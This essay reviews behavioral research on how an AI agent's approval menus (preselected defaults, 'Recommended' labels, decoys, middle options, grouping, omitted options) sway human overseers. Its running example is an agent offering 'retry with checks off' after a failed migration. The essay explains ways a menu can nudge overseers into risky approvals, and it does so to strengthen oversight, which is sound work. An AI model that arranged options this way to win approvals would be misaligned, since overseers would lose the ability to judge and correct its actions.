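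An experiment on light bulbs provides evidence that people treat a default as a reference point. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted a house with either traditional or energy-saving bulbs, and that they could switch to the other kind. About 44% chose traditional bulbs when those were already installed, compared with about 20% when the energy-saving ones were. People also tended to think of reasons for keeping the installed bulbs before reasons for switching. That is consistent with a reference point, although people could also come up with such reasons after taking the contractor's choice as a hint.

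For an approval screen, this suggests that the effects of a label and a preselection add up. "(Recommended)" is explicit advice, so the overseer doesn't have to infer which option the agent favors. Preselection saves a keystroke and means that the overseer has to give up the agent's choice to pick another. If "retry with checks off" is already selected, an employee may start by looking for a reason not to retry, instead of asking which of the four options is best, as they would have to if none were selected.

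### How large default effects are

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 experiments on defaults, with 73,675 participants in all. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice that would otherwise split evenly, that is roughly like raising the default option's share from 50% to 75%.

The results varied widely between studies, and some experiments found no effect. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and they had more influence when people were likely to see the default as advice or as the status quo. An agent's preselected option can easily be seen as both. But Jachimowicz and colleagues compared studies that differed in many respects, so this pattern is weaker evidence about mechanisms than an experiment that varies one mechanism at a time.

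A dispute over nudges, which are changes in presentation meant to steer a choice without restricting it, casts doubt on averages like this one. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, including defaults, and found an average effect of a little over 0.4 standard deviations. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data to correct for publication bias, which makes published averages too high because striking results get published and disappointing ones don't. The adjusted average was 0.04 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to less than 52%.

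That adjustment depends on assumptions about which results went missing. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids most of the guesswork by using the full records, including failures, of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with about 23 million people, nudges raised the desired behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In a comparable set of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

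Neither result shows that defaults have little effect. Maier and colleagues found that effects still varied widely after the adjustment, so some kinds of nudge may work well even if the average is close to zero. The nudge units mostly changed letters and messages, and rarely changed a default. Still, the dispute is a good reason to distrust 0.68 as a forecast, especially since many default experiments were small.

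In a more direct check, *Defaults Versus Framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated two classic default experiments with larger samples, totalling 1,920 people. Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation result was replicated. The other experiment, on whether people would agree to receive health information, showed no default effect this time, although the wording of the question still changed the answers. Default effects are real, but a team can't assume that its own screen has one, or that it is large.

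### Doctors and judges

Most of these experiments asked ordinary people about imaginary situations. Overseers make real decisions, often in a field they know, so studies of professionals are a closer comparison.

Electronic prescribing systems fill in a default pill count, which the doctor can change. *Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* (Chiu, Jean and colleagues, 2018) studied a hospital system that cut this default from 30 to 12 for opioid painkillers. The median prescription after surgery fell from 30 pills to 20. Doctors were also becoming more cautious about opioids in those years, so a before-and-after comparison may overstate the default's effect.

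In *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing in Emergency Departments* (2020), Montoy, Coralic and colleagues dealt with that problem by changing the default at random. Every few weeks, they switched two emergency departments between defaults of 5, 10 and 15 tablets and a blank field. Each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription. At that rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 adds about two tablets, whereas it would add ten if prescribers always accepted the default.

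A prescriber can compromise between the default and their own judgment by entering 8 or 12 tablets, but an overseer who has doubts about "retry with checks off" can't approve half of it. The kind of default that shifts every doctor's number slightly might therefore, on an approval screen, change the decisions of only the few overseers who were nearly undecided.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2023) studied Kentucky judges who received an algorithm's bail recommendation in some cases but not in others. The study was designed to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the algorithm's risk prediction. In borderline cases, a recommendation of lenient bail made judges about 40% more likely to grant it. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who followed it is easier to defend than one who acted alone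 if a released defendant commits a crime.

A judge who wants protection from blame may read the whole file, form a careful opinion, and still follow a recommendation that contradicts it. This differs from satisficing, where people save themselves the effort of thinking. Urging overseers to read more carefully would not help here.

### When disagreeing carries a cost

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this idea mathematically. In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and the person and the algorithm each have some information the other lacks. The person and the organization want the same outcomes, except that the person suffers an extra loss from being wrong after going against the recommendation.

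McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such a loss. The first is institutional: overruling an algorithm may lead to an audit or a public backlash. The second again involves the reference point. If people judge results against what following the advice would have produced, a mistake they make by ignoring it will hurt more than the same mistake made without advice.

In the migration example, rolling back is the safe action and retrying with checks off is the risky one. The employee's estimate of the chance that the faulty records will cause serious damage is p. S is the loss from rolling back when the retry would have been fine, and R is the loss from retrying when it does cause damage. D is the employee's extra personal loss from being wrong after going against the agent's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess allow D to differ between the two recommendations, but this example uses one value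 for simplicity.

With no recommendation, retrying has an expected cost of p × R and rolling back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S. The employee should retry as long as the first is no larger than the second, which gives this rule:

retry if p ≤ S / (S + R)

If the agent recommends retrying, a needless rollback costs the employee S + D instead of S:

retry if p ≤ (S + D) / (S + D + R)

If the agent recommends rolling back, a retry that goes wrong costs the employee R + D instead of R:

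retry if p ≤ S / (S + R + D)

Suppose a needless rollback costs 1 unit, a damaging retry costs 4, and being wrong against the agent's advice costs the employee 1 more.

| The agent's advice | Highest risk at which the employee retries |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Retry with checks off | 33% |
| Roll back | 17% |

Suppose the employee, after considering the records and the agent's advice, puts the risk at 30%. Retrying would cost the company 1.2 units on average and rolling back only 0.7, so the company wants a rollback. But if the agent has recommended the retry, rolling back has an expected cost to the employee of 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 units, so the employee retries. The employee's estimate of the risk was sound, but the company can't learn it from the approval.

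The recommendation has this effect even if it contains no information. If the agent chose its recommendation by flipping a coin and the employee knew this, the employee's estimate of the risk would not change, but the highest risk they would accept still would. If the employee's risk estimates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, they would approve 33% of the retries the agent recommended and 17% of those it didn't, a format effect of about 17 percentage points.

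A real recommendation usually contains information, so it should also change the employee's estimate of p. The model is useful because it separates this reasonable response from the fear of being wrong alone. An experiment that only counts how often people follow recommendations would mix the two.

If people are especially reluctant to overrule one of an algorithm's recommendations, McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm give that recommendation less often. In their example, a judge fears releasing anyone the algorithm recommends jailing, so the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise have recommended jail.

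McLaughlin and Spiess also propose letting the algorithm return "don't know" when its prediction is least certain. The person then knows that the risk is intermediate and can act on their own knowledge, because there is no advice to go against. An algorithm that normally shows a risk score, which people may treat as a recommendation, can withhold the score in such cases for the same reason. Withholding loses some information, so it helps only when the person's own knowledge is more useful than what is lost. Even then, they find that better design reduces the harm but does not remove it.

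The remedy needs an algorithm that can estimate its own uncertainty, and it doesn't address confident mistakes. It might make those worse if overseers learn that the agent recommends something only when it is confident and start to defer to it more. The model also doesn't show how large the extra penalty is for real overseers. An employee whose manager praises people for questioning the agent may feel hardly any penalty.

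OpenAI's early 2026 instructions did nearly the opposite. They had the model attach a recommended default to questions about preferences, whose answers it couldn't look up. Under McLaughlin and Spiess's reasoning, those are among the best questions to ask without a recommendation.

### When a recommendation is worth having

Recommendations also do a lot of good. The agent has read the error log, and the employee may not have. If the agent is right 95% of the time, an employee who ignores its advice is ignoring the best evidence available. They also save time, which matters when an overseer has dozens of requests to answer and only a few deserve much thought.

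Whether preselecting the recommended option is worth it depends on how many errors it lets through. Suppose that 5% of an agent's recommendations are wrong, that overseers catch 60% of the wrong ones when nothing is preselected, and that they catch only 20% when the recommended option is. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works for 1,000 decisions:

| | Nothing preselected | Recommended option preselected |
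|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by overseers | 30 | 10 |
| Approved anyway | 20 | 40 |
| Share of all decisions | 2% | 4% |

The agent is equally good in both columns, but twice as many of its errors get through with preselection. If preselection saves 20 seconds per decision, the company gains about five and a half hours over the 1,000 decisions but approves 20 more errors. This saves time overall only if an average error takes less than about 17 minutes to fix. Preselection might be worthwhile for suggested file names, but faulty customer records in a database could easily take days to repair.

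The number of errors that get through doesn't include correct recommendations that overseers wrongly reject, which preselection should make rarer. If overseers wrongly reject 3% of the 950 correct recommendations without preselection and 1% with it, these mistakes fall from about 29 to about 10. Total mistakes are then about 49 without preselection and 50 with it, so a company that measured only overall accuracy would see no reason to prefer either screen.

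The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious, though. Rejecting a safe retry loses a night's work, while approving a harmful one may lose weeks. Preselection makes the less serious mistake less common and the more serious one more common. For some requests the reverse is true, as when a hospital's system preselects a safe dose and the greater danger is that a tired doctor will change it.

The company can also avoid preselection without giving up the agent's advice. If the menu only labels an option "(Recommended)", an overseer who agrees can choose it with one extra keystroke. The label can still discourage disagreement, as it does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, but the overseer has to make a choice.

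## How do the number and mix of options change the choice?

Adding an option can draw people away from the existing ones, but it shouldn't make any of them more popular. If 40% of overseers approve "retry with checks off" when the only alternative is rolling back, no more than 40% should approve it after the agent adds a third option. Choice theorists call this rule regularity. It assumes that people have settled preferences, so someone who would rather roll back than retry won't switch to retrying just because they could also call an engineer.

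People sometimes have a good reason to break the rule. An overseer who sees "pause and call an engineer" among the options may infer that the failure is serious and decide against the retry. But some experiments have found violations even when the extra option carried little information. An agent that writes the menu decides how many options to offer and which ones.

### The second drug

In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed family doctors in Ontario a description of a patient with osteoarthritis. Some doctors, chosen at random, could prescribe one particular drug or no new drug. The others could also choose a second drug. Adding the second drug raised the share of doctors who prescribed nothing new from 28% to 47%.

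Redelmeier and Shafir argue that some doctors found it hard to choose between the two drugs and prescribed neither to avoid the choice. They found similar results among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about surgery on a neck artery, and among Ontario legislators deciding about hospital closures, although only 41 legislators took part. According to the Stanford University News Service, they cautioned that such effects are "often mild and by no means rampant" in medical decisions.

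Thirty years later, a larger trial found the opposite. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 American doctors two written cases. One was an updated version of the osteoarthritis case, in which the doctor was about to refer the patient to a surgeon and could also start a new anti-inflammatory drug. The share of doctors who chose a drug was 57.5% when one was offered and 67.8% when two were offered.

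In the other case, a patient with back pain wanted more of an opioid painkiller, and an alert suggested one to four anti-inflammatory drugs instead. The last column shows what would happen if doctors picked at random from all the options on the screen, including the opioid.

| Alternatives offered | Share choosing an alternative | Share if picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 67% |
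| 3 | 58.8% | 75% |
| 4 | 55.2% | 80% |

If doctors picked at random, the share choosing an alternative would rise with each added drug. But the share stayed about level after the second drug. Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors sorted the list into anti-inflammatories and everything else, and may have taken the larger number of anti-inflammatories as an implicit recommendation. Only about 67 doctors saw each of the longer lists, so the study could have missed a real difference of several percentage points between two and four drugs.

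The newer trial is probably the better guide. Altinger and colleagues registered their plan in advance and drew the drugs at random from a longer list, so that a doctor's preference for a particular drug couldn't explain the result. They note that an earlier attempt to repeat the 1995 finding also failed. But both experiments used imaginary patients, so neither shows what doctors do with real ones.

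The two findings imply opposite effects for an approval menu. Suppose an agent lists "roll back" next to three slightly different ways of retrying with checks off. If the 1995 result applies, more overseers will roll back to avoid choosing among the retries, but if the 2025 result applies, more will retry. Either outcome can occur without the agent intending it, because a model that has to list four options may write three variations on its first idea.

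### Longer lists and choice overload

Choice overload is the idea that too many options make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose. The best-known evidence comes from a grocery store, where Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. According to Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, more shoppers stopped at the table with 24 jams, but only 3% of them bought one, compared with 30% of those who saw 6. The larger display may also have drawn more people who were only curious. Iyengar and Lepper avoided that problem in a laboratory experiment, where 48% of people who had chosen from 6 chocolates accepted a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

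Later attempts to repeat these results with jam in a German supermarket, and with chocolates and jelly beans, found no overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was almost exactly zero, but the results varied a lot. Some experiments found overload, and others found a benefit from more choice.

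*Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) tried to explain that variation using 99 results from 7,202 people. It identified four factors that influence whether a large assortment causes overload: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of what they want, and what they are trying to do, such as make a decision or just browse. After accounting for these factors, the paper found a significant overall effect. The average can still be near zero, because overload under some conditions can cancel out the benefits of choice under others.

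A sleepy employee facing an unfamiliar database problem meets several of these conditions, and may also have to justify the decision the next morning. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?* (2009), Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd tested a range of possible causes in three studies with 598 people. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the need to justify one's choice was the only factor that increased choice overload.

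Even so, overload is unlikely to be a problem on most approval menus. The question tools of most coding agents allow no more than four options, whereas in the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined, even the small assortments averaged 7 and the large ones 34. The test version of Codex that accepts 32 options could show enough of them to cause overload. Overload would probably also affect overseers differently from jam shoppers, who can leave without buying. An overseer usually has to choose, and one who feels overwhelmed may just take the recommended option.

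These experiments measured whether people chose something and how they felt about it. They don't show whether a longer list leads to better decisions, which is the main question for oversight.

### Several AI advisers

The number of opinions shown about the same options can also vary. Tsuchiya and Baba (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026) tested this with 260 people recruited online in Japan. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to see their partner again. They first answered alone, then read advice from one, three or five AIs in turn and gave a final answer. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and people on their own were right about 64% of the time.

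Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one on any task.

Five advisers should help more than three if they make their mistakes independently. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers probably shared many mistakes, because they were all simple prediction programs built from the same 500 training cases. Five copies of one language model reviewing a migration plan would probably share many mistakes too.

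Agreement among the advisers also strongly influenced people. The table shows how often people with three AI advisers kept a correct first answer when two or all three advisers were wrong.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two of three AIs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting AI among the three greatly increased the chance that a person would stick to a correct answer. It also made people less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the other two AIs were right. On the income task, people who started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 46% of the time when they were split. With five advisers, a four-to-one split still improved accuracy on every task, but after a three-to-two split people did no better than they had alone.

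Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign agreement between the AIs at random, so the cases on which the AIs agreed may have looked more clear-cut to people too. That could account for part of the gap in the table, though probably not all of it.

### Lists that grow with uncertainty

An AI can show a short list of options when it is confident and a longer one when it isn't, instead of always showing four. One way to do this is to use a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%.

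The usual method for building one is conformal prediction. Suppose the company has records of 99 earlier failures for which engineers later worked out the right action. For each one, the agent gives every action on the menu a probability of being right, and the company notes the probability it gave to the action that really was right. It then sorts these 99 numbers from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. When a new failure comes in, the agent lists every action to which it gives a probability of at least 0.15:

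| Action | Unclear failure | Clear failure |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Patch the data and continue | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Pause and call an engineer | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Retry with checks off | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Options listed | 3 | 1 |

This works because, if the new failure is like the old ones, the probability the agent gives to its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. In 90 of those places, it is at or above the cutoff, so the right action is on the list. The agent's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but the lists get longer if they are poor.

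But the promise applies only on average. If 80% of failures are routine and the list includes the right action for 97% of those, it can omit the right action for 38% of the unusual ones and still include it for 90% of failures overall. The promise also fails if the new failures differ from the old ones, as they might after a software update.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found that people were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer just as often. The length of a prediction set gives people extra information, because the set is shorter when the model is more confident.

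*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed results. On easy images, prediction sets helped people no more, and sometimes less, than showing the AI's single best guess or a fixed number of guesses. They helped most with images unlike those the AI had trained on, especially when the sets were small. A long list is less useful because it rules out little and leaves the person with more to check. Some systems also forbid any answer outside the set, so the person can't choose the correct answer if the set omits it.

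### How many options are worth reading

Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, treat the length of a list as a trade-off between two kinds of work. A user can explain in detail what they want and get a few well-aimed recommendations, or explain little and search through many. In their model, the user's payoff is:

payoff = fit of the chosen item − c × (information in the request) − s × ln(n)

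Here n is the number of recommendations, ln is the natural logarithm, and c and s are the costs of communicating and searching. The request contains more information the more it narrows down the AI's beliefs about what the user wants.

The best number of recommendations grows quickly as the user leaves more unsaid. Suppose the right response to the failed migration depends on whether the backup works and whether customers need the system by morning. If the overseer answers neither question, there are four possible situations, and each might call for a different action. One answer leaves two situations, and with both answers, one recommendation may be enough. In an example with 15 product features, Dong and colleagues calculate that an AI should show about 15 recommendations.

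The best policy also depends on how the AI picks its recommendations. If it draws them at random from what it thinks the user might want, the user should sometimes give a partial explanation and look through several recommendations, depending on how much effort each takes. If it can favor items close to the user's request, then in the model the user should either explain a lot or search a lot, depending on which is easier, at least when products have many features.

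The model is purely theoretical, and two of its assumptions fit oversight badly. It assumes that search effort grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from two options to four takes the same extra effort as going from four to eight. That may suit headphones, where shoppers can rule out many products at a glance. But an overseer who has to investigate each action does about twice the work when the list doubles, which favors shorter lists. The model also assumes that the user always finds the best item on the list, whereas people who read menus often settle for an early one.

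### Decoys

The mix of options can influence a choice even when their number stays small. Suppose the agent offers these three:

| Option | Migration finished by | Faulty records let in |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back and start again | Tomorrow night | 0 |
| Retry with checks off | 3 a.m. | 200 |
| Retry in small batches with checks off | 5 a.m. | 200 |

The third option is a decoy. It is slower than the ordinary retry and no cleaner, so there is no reason to prefer it. But it isn't clearly worse than rolling back, because it finishes sooner. Comparing the rollback with the ordinary retry is hard because it means weighing time against clean data, while comparing the two retries is easy because the ordinary one is better. An overseer looking for a reason to approve something can now approve the ordinary retry because it is better than the decoy, although that isn't evidence that retrying is better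 than rolling back.

Huber, Payne and Puto demonstrated this effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), using choices among products such as cars, beers and restaurants. When they added an option that was clearly worse than one of the existing options but not the other, a larger share of participants chose the option that beat it. Researchers call this the attraction effect or decoy effect, and it violates regularity.

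Researchers disagree about how often the decoy effect occurs in practice. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that the effect appeared when people compared products described by numbers, but mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or experienced them directly. Yang and Lynn also failed to produce it in most of their attempts that year. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect has known limits. For example, people must notice that one option is better than the decoy, and must not already have a strong preference.

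*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a new test in which 501 Americans chose among printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality. The researchers planned the analysis in advance and found a significant decoy effect (p = 0.01). This supports both sides in a way, because the critics also found the effect in this setting, where written descriptions give two easily compared features.

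An approval menu also describes its options in words and rarely has columns of comparable figures. If the agent had written only "retry in small batches with checks off", many overseers wouldn't have realized that this was worse than the ordinary retry, so it wouldn't have made the ordinary retry look better to them. A table that lists time, cost and risk for every option helps overseers compare them, but it can also make a decoy more effective, because overseers can more easily see that it is worse than another option.

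### Middle options

An option can also gain by being in the middle, which is called the compromise effect. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Simonson found that products tended to gain share when a third product made them a compromise between two extremes. Suppose the migration menu offers "roll back" and "retry with checks off", and the agent adds "remove the checks permanently". The retry, which was the risky choice on the shorter menu, now looks moderate.

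Henry Kissinger, a US national security adviser and later secretary of state, complained in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) that officials wrote option papers that appeared to offer several choices but contained only one real option, placed in the middle. His joking example was a choice between nuclear war, the present policy and surrender. This is more extreme than Simonson's experiments, in which people could reasonably have chosen any of the products. Kissinger's policymaker chooses the middle option more because the others are unacceptable than because it is a compromise.

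Extreme options can also influence judgment by changing what people compare the other options with. *Response alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) describes a German survey that asked people which foods were typically German. More people picked potatoes and noodles when rice came before them on the list. A related experiment found a similar effect when the extreme item was in an earlier question instead of on the same list. People rated other drinks as more typically German after estimating how many Germans drink vodka than after estimating how many drink beer. So if an agent first asks whether to delete the faulty records, and then asks whether to switch off the checks, the second option could seem mild.

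Evidence for the compromise effect is less consistent than for this kind of contrast. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* (2025) cites earlier studies that found both decoy and compromise effects in choices about consumer products, lotteries, political candidates and policies. But Peng and colleagues found no compromise effect in the same 501 people who showed a decoy effect (p = 0.38). They did find one among people who took well over the average time to answer, but they hadn't planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence. Slow answers may also reflect indecision as well as attention.

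Still, it fits what Simonson had found. People who picked the compromise in his experiments tended to find the decision harder and think about it longer, and both the decoy and compromise effects were stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others. "I took the middle course" and "it was clearly better than this other one" are both easy reasons to give a manager. If people favor these options because they are easy to justify, asking overseers to slow down and explain their approvals could strengthen both effects, even though it should reduce the preference for options at the top.

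Peng and colleagues also gave the choices to "digital twins", language models that were each supplied with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins showed no decoy effect, and their compromise effect was reversed. A company that tested its menus only on simulated overseers could therefore miss a bias that human overseers have.

### Grouping

Menus often combine several options on one line, and that can make each of them less popular. The agent might offer:

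- Retry with checks off
- Patch the data and continue
- Stop for tonight (either roll back or call an engineer)

If an AI lists two risky actions on separate lines and puts two cautious ones together on a third, all four are still available, but the grouping can influence which one the overseer picks. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) called this effect partition dependence in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. They studied it mainly where people divide something, such as money among several recipients, and tend to spread it evenly across the groups they see.

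An overseer who approves a single action can't spread approvals across groups of options, but *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein) found that grouping affects single choices too. In one experiment, people chose one of three animal charities and three environmental charities to receive $10. When each animal charity had its own line and the environmental ones shared a line, 85% of people chose an animal charity, compared with 53% when the grouping was reversed. In another experiment, people chose one of six gambles, some of which they would play for real money. When a single border enclosed the three riskier gambles, 7% of people picked one of them, compared with 22% when each had its own border.

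Across all of their experiments, grouping shifted choices by an average of 28 percentage points, far more than most order effects. Extra effort can't explain the shift. In the charity experiment, for example, people wrote down the name of their choice, which took the same effort however the menu was arranged. On an approval screen, a grouped option may also need a second click, which would add to the effect.

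One of two explanations Tannenbaum and colleagues tested is that options on separate lines attract more attention. If so, people should choose unpleasant options less often when they are on separate lines, because they would think more about the drawbacks. But when people had to choose a household chore, 82% picked an indoor one when the indoor chores had separate lines, compared with 44% when those chores shared a line. So while order effects might reverse when every option is unattractive, separate lines apparently still make people more likely to choose the options listed that way.

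The other explanation is that people take a separate line as a sign that an option is popular. People estimated that others more often chose options with their own lines. When they estimated each category's popularity before seeing the grouped menu, the effect on their choices fell from 41 points to 29, so this inference accounts for part of the effect. *Comparison, Grouping, and Preference* proposes instead that people mostly compare each option with the others in its group. If every option has real drawbacks, those comparisons make each of them look worse.

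Few of the participants had much at stake, and none were experts. Altinger and colleagues describe a more relevant study, in which doctors were 11 points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when these were listed together on one line and each preferred treatment had its own line. Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people with more experience of the options or stronger preferences. Some kinds of grouping may not affect choices. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three experiments with 300 participants, using one of Fox's designs in which people choose candy from several bowls, and found no clear effect.

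### Ranges of numbers

Agents sometimes prompt people for a number, such as a spending limit, with a list of ranges to choose from. People take the ranges as a sign of what is normal. Schwarz and Hippler describe an experiment in which Germans reported how much television they watched each day. One version of the question offered answers from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". With the first version, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, and with the second, 37.5% did.

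According to Schwarz and Hippler, people assume that the middle of the scale represents typical behavior and the ends represent unusual behavior, and they use this to estimate an amount they can't remember exactly. The effect disappeared when people could refresh their memory, for instance by browsing a program guide.

Professionals make similar inferences. Experienced doctors were more likely to see a symptom that occurred "twice a week" as a sign of serious illness when the patient had reported it on a scale of low frequencies, where twice a week looks like a lot.

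One of Tannenbaum and colleagues' experiments involved a decision about money, which is closer to authorizing spending than reporting a habit is. They asked 801 people how much of $10 they wanted to pass on to a stranger, with real payments for a few randomly chosen pairs. People first picked a range and then an exact amount. In one version, four of the five ranges were below $2, and in the other, only one was. The share who gave at least $2 rose from 54% in the first version to 73% in the second, and the average gift from $2.88 to $3.45.

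Nearly half of the participants gave either nothing or exactly half, which are obvious amounts to choose without looking at the ranges. Among the rest, 32% gave at least $2 in the first version and 76% did in the second. Like the people who had already settled on half, an overseer with a firm budget in mind has less reason to rely on the ranges.

Now suppose the migration agent wants to rent extra computing power to finish by morning and asks for a spending limit. It could offer either of these menus:

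| Menu 1 | Menu 2 |
|---|---|
| Up to $50 | Up to $200 |
| $51 to $100 | $201 to $400 |
| $101 to $150 | $401 to $600 |
| $151 to $200 | $601 to $800 |
| More than $200 | More than $800 |

Both menus cover every possible amount, but a $150 limit looks fairly generous on the first and falls in the lowest range on the second. An overseer who doesn't know what such jobs cost, and picks the middle range as a compromise, approves up to $150 on the first menu and up to $600 on the second. An overseer who has just looked up last month's bill can use that as a better guide.

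## What is lost when the overseer can only pick from the list?

Order, defaults and decoys affect which of the listed options overseers choose. Leaving an option off the list also matters, because people rarely give an answer that isn't on it, and adding an "Other" box changes this very little. For some tasks, though, people do better when they have to choose from the list.

### The same question with and without a list

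Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran some of the best-known split-ballot experiments on this in the 1970s. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes one in which some people answered an open question, "What would you most prefer in a job?", and others picked the answer they most preferred from a card listing five.

| Answer | With the card | Without the card |
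|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | About the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | About the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Something else | About 1% | Nearly 60% |

Among people who weren't shown the card, 17.0% said they wanted satisfaction, 15.4% pleasant work and 14.9% good working conditions. None of these was on the card, yet almost everyone who saw it picked one of its five answers.

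Schuman and Presser wondered whether they had written a bad list, so they built a new one from the answers people had given in their own words and ran two more experiments. Even the new list covered only 58% of the open answers, and people still chose the answers common to the open and closed questions at different rates.

The gap can be even larger for a single answer. Schuman and Presser asked people for the most important thing children should learn to prepare them for life. According to Intropsych's *Other Problems with Polls*, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% mentioned it when they were given no list.

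These results don't show that the open answers were the true ones. Schwarz and Hippler point out that an open question tests recall, while a list tests recognition, which is easier. People also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention or that they aren't sure the questioner wants to hear, so parents may care a great deal about independent thinking and never bring it up.

A list can also clarify the question. Krosnick and Presser mention an experiment in which fewer people named crime as the country's most important problem when the question was open, presumably because they thought of crime as a local problem. Kalton and Schuman add that closed answers sometimes seem to classify people more accurately than open ones, although the evidence is indirect.

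A menu can help an overseer by reminding them of what is possible, and the harm comes from the options it omits. If the agent in the migration example asked only "What should happen now?", an employee might not mention rolling back, because they had forgotten about the backup or assumed the agent had already ruled it out.

### How a missing option changes the ranking

A list can change the ranking of answers as well as the share each one gets. More people chose advancement than high income with the card, but without it advancement fell to 1.8% while income kept about the same share. Krosnick and Presser warn that the ranking can differ whenever a list omits answers that many people would have given.

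This happens because people whose preferred answer is missing have to choose something else, and they don't spread themselves evenly over what remains. Suppose 100 overseers see the migration menu, and the agent then leaves out option D. These numbers are invented:

| Action | Full menu | Overseers who switch from D | Menu without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: roll back | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| B: retry with checks off | 15 | 8 | 23 |
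| C: patch the data and continue | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| D: pause and call an engineer | 40 | – | – |

On the full menu, rolling back beats patching by 25 to 20. Without D, patching wins by 42 to 35, because many of the people who wanted an engineer also wanted to save the night's work, and patching is the closest option left. Nobody has changed their mind about rolling back or patching. The result is also consistent with regularity, which allows the remaining options to become more popular when one is removed.

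A company that reads its logs would conclude that overseers favor patching, although only 20 of the 100 preferred it and the most popular action would not appear in the logs.

Lists can also create apparent differences between groups. In the job experiment, men who saw the card were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. If a company's support staff approved more patches than its engineers did, the two teams might disagree about patching, or they might just have different second choices when D is missing.

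### Why an "Other" box repairs little

In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested what people do with a deliberately bad list. They asked some Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They gave others a list of four problems that people seldom named: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. They also invited this second group to name a different problem. Only about 2% of the people asked the open question named any of the four, but 60% of those given the list picked one of them.

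Krosnick and Presser cite this experiment, along with one from 1951, as evidence that adding "Other" is generally ineffective. Schwarz and Hippler report that people rarely choose it, and that opinions missing from a list mostly go unreported even when "Other" is offered.

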